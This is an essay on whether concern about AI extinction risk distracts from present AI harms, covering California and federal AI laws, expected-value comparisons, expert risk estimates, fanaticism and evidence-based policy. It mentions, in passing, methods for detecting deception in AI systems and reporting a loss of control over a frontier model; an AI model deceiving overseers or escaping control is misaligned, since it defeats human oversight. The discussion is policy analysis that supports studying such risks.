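Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the warnings. After adjustment for general interest in AI, searches about extinction had no clear effect on most searches about present harms. They were associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League. The adjustment assumes that nothing else influences both kinds of search, which is unrealistic.

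*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) relies on evidence of this kind to conclude that fears of distraction may be overstated. The evidence does make a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms implausible. But it covers only a few months and a handful of organisations, and foundations may have chosen some of the recipients before the warnings. AI was also becoming a much bigger subject, so funding for present harms could have grown and still been smaller than it would have been without the warnings.

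The evidence that concern about catastrophe draws researchers away from present harms is mostly anecdotal. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper replying to critics of talk about extinction, cites a 2023 Washington Post article on how universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". Whether this took researchers away from present harms depends on what the students would otherwise have done. A student who would have joined a hedge fund, for example, would not have studied biased algorithms anyway.

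### Chatbot laws and frontier-model laws

California is a good place to see whether laws on catastrophic risk and present harms compete, because its legislature took up both in the same sessions. On September 29, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which covers frontier models, the most advanced ones. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership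 in protecting children* (2025).

Much the same happened in September 2026. On September 9 Newsom signed two laws on independent auditors for AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. The next day he signed 13 laws to protect children online, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. One of them, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. A child may use a companion chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the limits, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was an author of both Adam's Law and AB 1405.

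This shows that one legislature, and even one legislator, can deal with both. It doesn't rule out competition, because the chatbot laws might have been stricter if nobody had been working on frontier models. But Newsom's vetoes suggest that stricter bills failed for reasons that had little to do with a shortage of attention. In 2025, hours after signing SB 243, he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the software would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill on frontier models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. In each field, a milder bill became law the year after the veto. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that he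 had rejected earlier online safety bills as too restrictive or premature.

Both kinds of protection can also fail together. A 2026 bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors could use, a child protection plan. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If the White House objected mainly to the rules for frontier models, putting both protections in one bill deprived Utah's children of one they might otherwise have had.

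Federal law could do more damage to present protections. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a draft in September 2026. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. If a law like that cancelled Adam's Law without replacing it with an equivalent, an effort to prevent catastrophe would have removed a safeguard against a present harm.

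Congress also has less time for AI than California's legislature seems to have. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will pursue laws on data centres, frontier models, workers and civil rights, under a president from the other party. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders have already lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. If Congress passes only one AI law in the next two years, its choice of subject will test the distraction argument better than anything California has done.

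### What companies gain from the warnings

Several heads of AI companies have warned of disaster and then signed a voluntary agreement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 six executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, joined President Trump in an accord that relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors. This fits the charge against the companies fairly well, because an executive who warns about superintelligence and promises to supervise his own company can look responsible without accepting a legal duty.

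OpenAI's support for legislation is evidence against the charge that attention to catastrophe takes away from present harms. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed Adam's Law and both auditor laws, and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. This support may have required little of OpenAI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that the auditor laws do not require any company to have an audit. Rules based on capability would apply to the most powerful models, so they would probably not cover software like nH Predict. In the lawsuits over deaths, OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is a product.

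Other parts of the industry resist regulation without mentioning catastrophe. The Business Software Alliance opposed the auditor laws because they could add to a patchwork of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

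AI companies are unlikely to be warning of catastrophe as a deliberate plot to avoid regulation. Companies usually oppose regulation by arguing about its cost, and Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. Telling the public that a product might end civilisation would be a poor way to keep governments from intervening, and calls for Congress to act have grown louder. More plausibly, AI companies prefer discussing future systems, which they know more about than anyone else, to discussing deaths over which they are being sued.

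### The premise that carries the weight

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI
   - technology executives dominate debates on policy while arguing for self-regulation
   - AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks
   - politicians concentrate on laws for future systems.
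2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of premise 1. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they have money and power. Swoboda and colleagues found limited evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future, and they mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That reply is weaker now, because by the autumn of 2026 company leaders were publicly debating how fast future AI should advance. The claim about politicians is the weakest of the four, given California's record.

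Premise 2 matters more, because all four effects could be real without taking anything away from work on present harms. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, including $8 million on present harms, and decides to split the money equally in response to warnings of extinction. If its budget stays the same, work on present harms loses $3 million. If it also doubles its budget because of the warnings, that work gains $2 million, even though its share falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Premise 2 is true only where the total budget or time doesn't grow enough to make up for the smaller share.

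Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction. But their reconstruction of the critics' argument includes four effects, when the critics need only one of them to occur in one institution with a fixed budget. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

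### The reverse charge

Attention to present harms could also take away from attention to catastrophe, and some critics want it to. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

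Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms. Their article does not report whether that group became less concerned about extinction, but they published the data, so someone else could check.

The legal record gives a little support to the reverse charge, that attention to present harms takes away from catastrophic risk. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on frontier models, he made something close to a present-harms argument, objecting that the bill set standards by a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. Child safety has also had more success since then. Adam's Law requires companies to undergo independent child-safety audits, and American states passed more than two dozen child-safety laws on social media and AI in 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading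 AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, while keeping state rules that protect minors. A revision announced in November would let stricter state laws survive.

Rules for frontier models would probably be no stricter if fewer people worried about children. Such rules have powerful opponents, including Trump, who resists anything that might slow an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. Child-safety laws, by contrast, have support from both parties and from grieving parents who speak for them.

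### Who decides what "safety" means

The critics' best reply is that present harms lose out earlier, when a small number of people decide which problems deserve attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and institutions' agendas. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers reasoned that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That is sensible for one summit, but if every prominent meeting reasoned the same way, present harms would always be left to other bodies.

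*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a definition can have a similar effect. Suppose a researcher studies why VioGén gives low risk ratings to some women who are later killed. Her work belongs to the field if "AI safety" means preventing harm from AI, but if it means preventing catastrophes from future systems, her project automatically gets lower priority, and governments that consult experts on AI safety will not consult her. Under the narrower definition, companies could also talk about safety while resisting rules for the products they already sell. A student who notices which subjects attract fellowships may never propose a project like hers, and grant records would not show that it was missing.

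So far, this argument describes how attention to catastrophe could distract from present harms, but it doesn't measure whether it does. Lawmakers, at least, still use "safety" to include protecting children who talk to chatbots.

### Evidence that could reveal a distraction

The Hugging Face attack could be used to test whether news of a frightening AI incident displaces news of other harms. The company disclosed the attack on July 16, 2026, and the timing was unrelated to events in hiring, policing or health insurance. Researchers could count the articles about AI in those fields in the weeks before and after. A drop in the number of articles, and not just in their share of all AI coverage, would suggest that the attack displaced other news.

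For legislatures, someone could classify every AI bill by subject and record how many hours committees spent on each subject. The CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in American states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Several years of such data could show whether states that take up frontier models pass fewer laws on present harms than similar states that don't. Lobbying records would help test the charge against companies, because they could show which bills a company opposed in private after supporting others in public.

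Careers are harder to study, but programmes that train people to work on catastrophic risk reject some applicants who are almost as good as those they accept. Researchers could ask both groups a few years later what work they do. The programmes are taking people away from present harms if many of the rejected applicants work on bias or surveillance, but not if most of them write ordinary commercial software. Foundations could provide similar evidence by publishing the grant applications they narrowly turned down, along with what they funded instead.

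A better survey experiment would send people headlines for several months and then ask them to divide 100 hours of a legislature's time among extinction, chatbots, biased software and subjects unrelated to AI, such as road repairs. Because the total is fixed, people who gave extinction more time would have to give something else less, and their answers would show whether they took the time from another AI issue or from an unrelated subject.

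## How to weigh known harms against an uncertain catastrophe

Even if the distraction argument is wrong about attention in general, a foundation with money for one more grant has to choose between reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe. The standard method is to compare the expected value of each option, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

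### Two programmes that cost the same

Suppose Programme A makes hospital software and self-driving cars safer, and prevents 200 deaths a year for ten years. Programme B lowers the chance that some event will kill all 8 billion people during those ten years. If B lowers that chance by an amount d, it prevents 8 billion × d deaths on average. The two programmes break even when

d = (200 × 10) ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000025

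or 1 in 4 million. If B does better than that, it saves more lives on average than A.

B cannot remove more risk than there is, so the smaller the risk is to begin with, the larger the share of it that B has to remove:

| Chance of the event within ten years | Share of that risk B must remove to match A |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 4 |
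| 1 in 10 million | B cannot match A |

Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 4 million, so d is a guess. It may well be zero, but B could still save more lives than A on average. If there is a 90 per cent chance that B achieves nothing and a 10 per cent chance that it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, the average reduction is 1 in 1 million. That equals 8,000 lives, four times as many as A saves.

It matters much more if d might be negative. A safety programme could attract investment and so speed up AI development, as Cappelen and colleagues warned, or it could slow down a careful company and let a careless one take the lead. Suppose B still has a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing, but a 6 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 4 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. B now saves 1,600 lives on average, and A is better. If the chances are 7 and 3 per cent,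 B saves 3,200 and is better again. Moving one percentage point from the chance of harm to the chance of benefit reverses the decision, and hardly anyone knows the side effects of a safety programme that precisely.

A very wide range of guesses causes a different problem. Someone might think d is equally likely to be 1 in 1 billion, 1 in 100 million, 1 in 10 million, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100,000. The middle guess is worth 800 lives, which favours A. But the average of the five is worth about 17,800 lives, which favours B, and 90 per cent of that comes from the highest guess. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The average is still the right number to use for saving as many lives as possible, but here it depends almost entirely on whether the highest guess should be included.

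### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

Several groups have tried to estimate the risk numerically. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. About 10 per cent of the 19,874 people it invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In 2022 it also ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training in prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller study in which the institute brought together 22 people who already disagreed about the danger.

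| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
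| Concerned participants in the smaller study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants in the smaller study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

Individual researchers differ even more. Their answers in an earlier round of the AI Impacts survey ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, as Kauk notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, but their estimate of 10 per cent adds little evidence because the models learned from what people had written.

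Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

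Estimates differ partly because the questions differ. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that 272 experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that might kill millions. The study itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also counts financial losses of $100 billion or more as "catastrophic". A cyberattack that cost that much and killed no one would be terrible, but it would not be evidence about the risk of extinction.

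Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use any of these numbers. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

1. Use a record of similar events, as a car insurer does. For extinction by AI there is none.
2. Use a well-tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often a large one should come. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.
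3. Ask people with good judgment, whose answers in this case differ by a factor of 100 or more.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal doubts that we can extrapolate from deaths caused by AI to larger disasters, as we might from small asteroids to large ones. Titotal's reasons are that there have been too few deaths to establish a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe only current technology.

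A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, who therefore has an interest in the answer, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities at least make people accountable, since others can track whose predictions come true. That works for elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason to doubt that it works for rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from their scores that the first was better.

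Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says people need to be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it.

So these numbers are guesses. But the foundation can't avoid guessing, because choosing A is a bet that d is below 1 in 4 million. It doesn't need an exact figure, only a view on whether d is above or below that break-even point. If the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is spread evenly over the decades to 2100, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, B has to remove roughly 1/600 of the risk to break even. For the concerned group, it has to remove about 1/100,000. Two people from opposite groups could therefore make the same choice, depending on how much they think one grant can achieve, which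 none of these surveys' headline figures measures.

A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that policymakers need to estimate how much a policy would change the risk, but it is unclear what an estimate of extinction risk assumes about people's efforts to prevent it. If everyone were sure that engineers would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, they would put the risk of an impact near zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be foolish.

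Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They object to governments using the estimates to restrict people's freedom, because a government owes its citizens a justification that reasonable people could accept. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include the foundation. Even for governments, weak estimates are a better reason to oppose a ban on AI development than to oppose funding research. Another reader asked how they could consider the risk so uncertain and still be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk.

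### Whether tiny chances of vast disasters should count

Some people accept the arithmetic but distrust its conclusions. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward, produced by magic. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it, so Pascal hands over his wallet if he simply maximises expected value.

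In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a benefit, however small, is better than a certain but modest benefit if the possible benefit is large enough. This view is hard to reject. Suppose you can save 10 lives for certain, or have a 99 per cent chance of saving 100. Most people would take the second option. They would probably also accept multiplying the chance by 0.99 again to save 1,000, and so on. After 2,000 such steps, the number of lives is unimaginably large and the chance of saving them is about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who would still rather save the 10 has to either refuse a step that looks like a clear improvement on the one before, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

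Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out an argument of this kind in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) and find every response to it unattractive. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for the fanatical conclusion on the grounds that the alternatives are worse.

The paradox needs stakes that can grow without limit. If only people now alive count, the steps end after the eighth, with a billion lives at stake and a 92 per cent chance of saving them. Under the same limit, a programme with less than a 1 in 4 million chance of success cannot outweigh Programme A in the foundation's choice, however bad the catastrophe it aims to prevent. But 1 in 4 million is still a very small chance, and someone could reasonably prefer saving 2,000 people almost for certain to funding a programme that will almost certainly save nobody.

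The objection doesn't apply, however, to anyone who puts the risk at several per cent. An engineer who refuses to open a bridge with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing isn't acting on a tiny probability. Hubinger and the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey may be badly wrong about the risk, but their estimates aren't tiny either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence makes belief rational. But they also say that even a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, which is why they challenge the estimates.

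Even if the risk is large, one grant may reduce it only slightly, so d may be tiny. The same is true of one vaccination in a campaign against an epidemic. If 10,000 grants like B would together reduce the risk from 5 to 4 per cent, each contributes 1 in 1 million on average. Refusing every grant because its own contribution is tiny would give up the whole reduction, which would save 80 million lives on average. The same money spent on 10,000 copies of Programme A would save 20 million, even if the last copy worked as well as the first.

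Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent but thinks nobody can reduce it should still choose A, because d is then zero. That choice has nothing to do with fanaticism.

### What people already harmed can claim

Counting lives saved leaves out who caused the harm and what they owe. A hospital that carelessly injures a patient can't refuse to pay compensation by arguing that the money would save more lives if spent on vaccines. Likewise, if the families suing OpenAI are right, the company owes them a remedy however likely extinction is. Müller and Spielkamp's argument that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh basic rights also applies here.

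This is a strong argument about the duties of companies and of governments that use AI. It applies less to a foundation that has harmed nobody and can fund either cause. Also, if a catastrophe happened within ten years, nearly everyone it killed would be someone alive today, including the women VioGén has rated and the families in the lawsuits. They could object that companies had exposed them to a serious danger without asking them.

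We can't really identify the people Programme A would save either. We know Elaine Herzberg's name because she died, but we don't know which patient's sepsis a better model will catch in three years. If A's benefits were spread equally across everyone in the world, each person's chance of dying over the ten years would fall by 1 in 4 million, the same reduction B offers at the break-even point.

A differs in that its benefits go mostly to people who are already in more danger, such as hospital patients. Many people think those in the greatest danger should come first. If the foundation therefore counts each life A saves as ten, the break-even point moves to 1 in 400,000. Fairness could decide a close case, but it won't settle a disagreement between people whose estimates of d differ by a factor of a thousand.

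### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Suppose another 92 billion people would otherwise be born over the coming centuries. With 100 billion lives at stake instead of 8 billion, B breaks even at 1 in 50 million.

Some philosophers would not count people who would never be born because of a catastrophe, since someone who never exists cannot be worse off for it. Others reply that a world where billions of people have good lives is better than an empty one, even if nobody is there to regret the loss. Evidence about AI won't resolve this old disagreement.

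Counting the 92 billion future people changes the foundation's choice only if d lies between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 4 million. Above that range, B is better even if only people now alive count, and below it, A is better even with the future people included. Adding many more future people, over millions of years or on other planets, would lower the break-even point further, but it would also bring back the problem of the mugger, because the stakes could then grow to offset almost any probability, however small. A case for B based on a probability of several per cent and the lives of people now alive is much harder to dismiss.

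### Other ways to choose

Some approaches do not need an estimate of d, or need a less exact one.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises the precautionary rule that we should avoid any action that might be dangerous. Regulation can be dangerous too, for instance when it delays a useful medicine, so the rule can forbid both acting and not acting. He defends a narrower principle for cases where people cannot assign probabilities and one possible outcome is catastrophic. It can then make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that this doesn't mean giving up too much.

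The principle is of little use to the foundation because extinction is the worst outcome under both programmes, and B only makes it less likely. It is more useful for deciding whether to release a particular AI system, since not releasing the system removes its worst outcome. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-management frameworks class a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", which would normally make preventive measures compulsory. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

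Sætra and Danaher cite an older warning that we can overlook real threats to our existence or imagine ones that don't exist. Precaution protects against the first mistake but makes the second more harmful.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who challenged their confidence added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Requiring hospitals to be able to keep working without their computers would meet both conditions, because it would help in an ordinary software failure and in a national cyberattack.

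These measures are not always the best choice. Suppose a third programme does half as much as A for present harms and half as much as B against catastrophe. If d is zero, the third programme saves 1,000 lives where A would have saved 2,000. If d is 1 in 400,000, it saves 11,000 where B would have saved 20,000. A government with divided voters may need a programme like this, which is never the best of the three but avoids the worst result in both cases.

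**Spending each million where it saves the most lives.** The first million spent on a problem usually achieves more than the tenth. Suppose successive millions spent on present harms save 120, 60, 40, 30, 24 and 20 lives, and successive millions spent on preventing catastrophe save half as many on average. With 6 million to spend, the foundation should put 4 million into present harms and 2 million into preventing catastrophe, which would save 340 lives on average. Putting all 6 million into present harms would save only 294, even though the first million saves more lives there.

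There is therefore a reason to split money evenly between the two causes besides compromise between their supporters, but it depends on the causes being similarly effective. If money spent on preventing catastrophe did 100 times as much good as money spent on present harms, all 6 million should go to preventing catastrophe.

Paying for evidence before choosing a programme can save more lives. Suppose programme B is equally likely to do nothing or to lower the risk by 1 in 2 million. On average it saves 2,000 lives, the same as programme A. If a study could show whether B works, the foundation would choose B if it did, saving 4,000 lives, and A if it didn't, saving 2,000. The average would rise to 3,000. Even if the study took up two of the programme's ten years and cut its benefits by a fifth, the average would be 2,400.

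No study could directly measure a change of 1 in 2 million, but a study could test something that B depends on, such as whether a method for detecting deception in AI systems works at all. If the method fails, B probably fails too.

### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for evidence can be dangerous if AI changes faster than researchers can study it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues, who had guidance from over 100 experts, don't recommend a particular policy.

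The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions two kinds of rule that could ease the dilemma. One requires specific precautions when new evidence of danger appears, but it has no effect if the danger stays hidden until it is too late. The other requires a developer to give evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, which may keep a harmless model off the market because nobody knows how to prove it harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the idea of the dilemma, so the idea has reached at least one government, which later passed a law.

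People disagree about how much evidence a government should need before it acts. In 2024, when California was considering its first bill on frontier models, members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand how much danger AI adds beyond that of other computer systems.

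*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues that such a high standard makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to produce more. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. A policy that relies only on existing evidence will also neglect effects that are much harder to study than others.

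To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce information. They list 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, only one of the 15, a government institute that studies AI, was fully in place in the United States in February 2025. California's SB 53 has since added a few of the others for developers in that state.

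Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's demands for more proof. They point out that a prominent article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies. The omission is a good reason to check the article's claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. The article asks for strong evidence only before "highly committal policy" and, like Casper and colleagues, calls for incident reporting and monitoring. The two sides are closer on process rules than the tobacco comparison suggests, and they disagree mainly about bans and limits on development.

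A high standard of evidence can also work against people who put present harms first. Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser, dismissed the case for rules against biased AI because there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination. People who reject rules on catastrophic risk for lack of evidence should expect others to use the same argument against rules on hiring software.

The 15 measures would do more to help prevent a catastrophe than to reduce present harms. Most of them apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they would reveal little about nH Predict or VioGén. The useful process rule for those systems would require insurers and police forces to release the figures that would show whether the software leads to deaths.

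### The numbers in the law

Lawmakers have already had to decide how large a harm must be before a law applies, and they have chosen very different numbers.

| Rule | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property or the environment |
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion |
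| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as in California | The same as in California |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version), "severe harm" | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents, which are events that have already happened. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a system can qualify even if nobody is injured. Sætra and Danaher note that the Act rests on the assumption that a system's danger depends on where people use it, and they doubt that this captures every risk. However, the Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

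The American laws require large developers to explain how they assess and reduce the risk of a future catastrophe. New York's legislature originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and later amendments brought the law into line with California's. OpenAI's framework is the company's own policy, and its definition of severe harm helps determine which abilities the company tests for.

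Even the largest of these numbers is far below 8 billion. An event that kills 51 people is a disaster on the scale of a plane crash. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, compared with 35 per cent among the general public. Lawmakers can choose a threshold of this size without settling the argument about extinction.

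However, a per-incident threshold excludes deaths that happen one at a time. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides in a year, no single incident would come near 50 deaths. California's separate laws on companion chatbots partly address this. SB 53 also requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model that injures or kills even one person.

The laws leave a larger gap in war. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use only for military purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. More than 150 people died at the school in Minab, three times California's threshold, but neither law would have required anyone to report whether the targeting software contributed.
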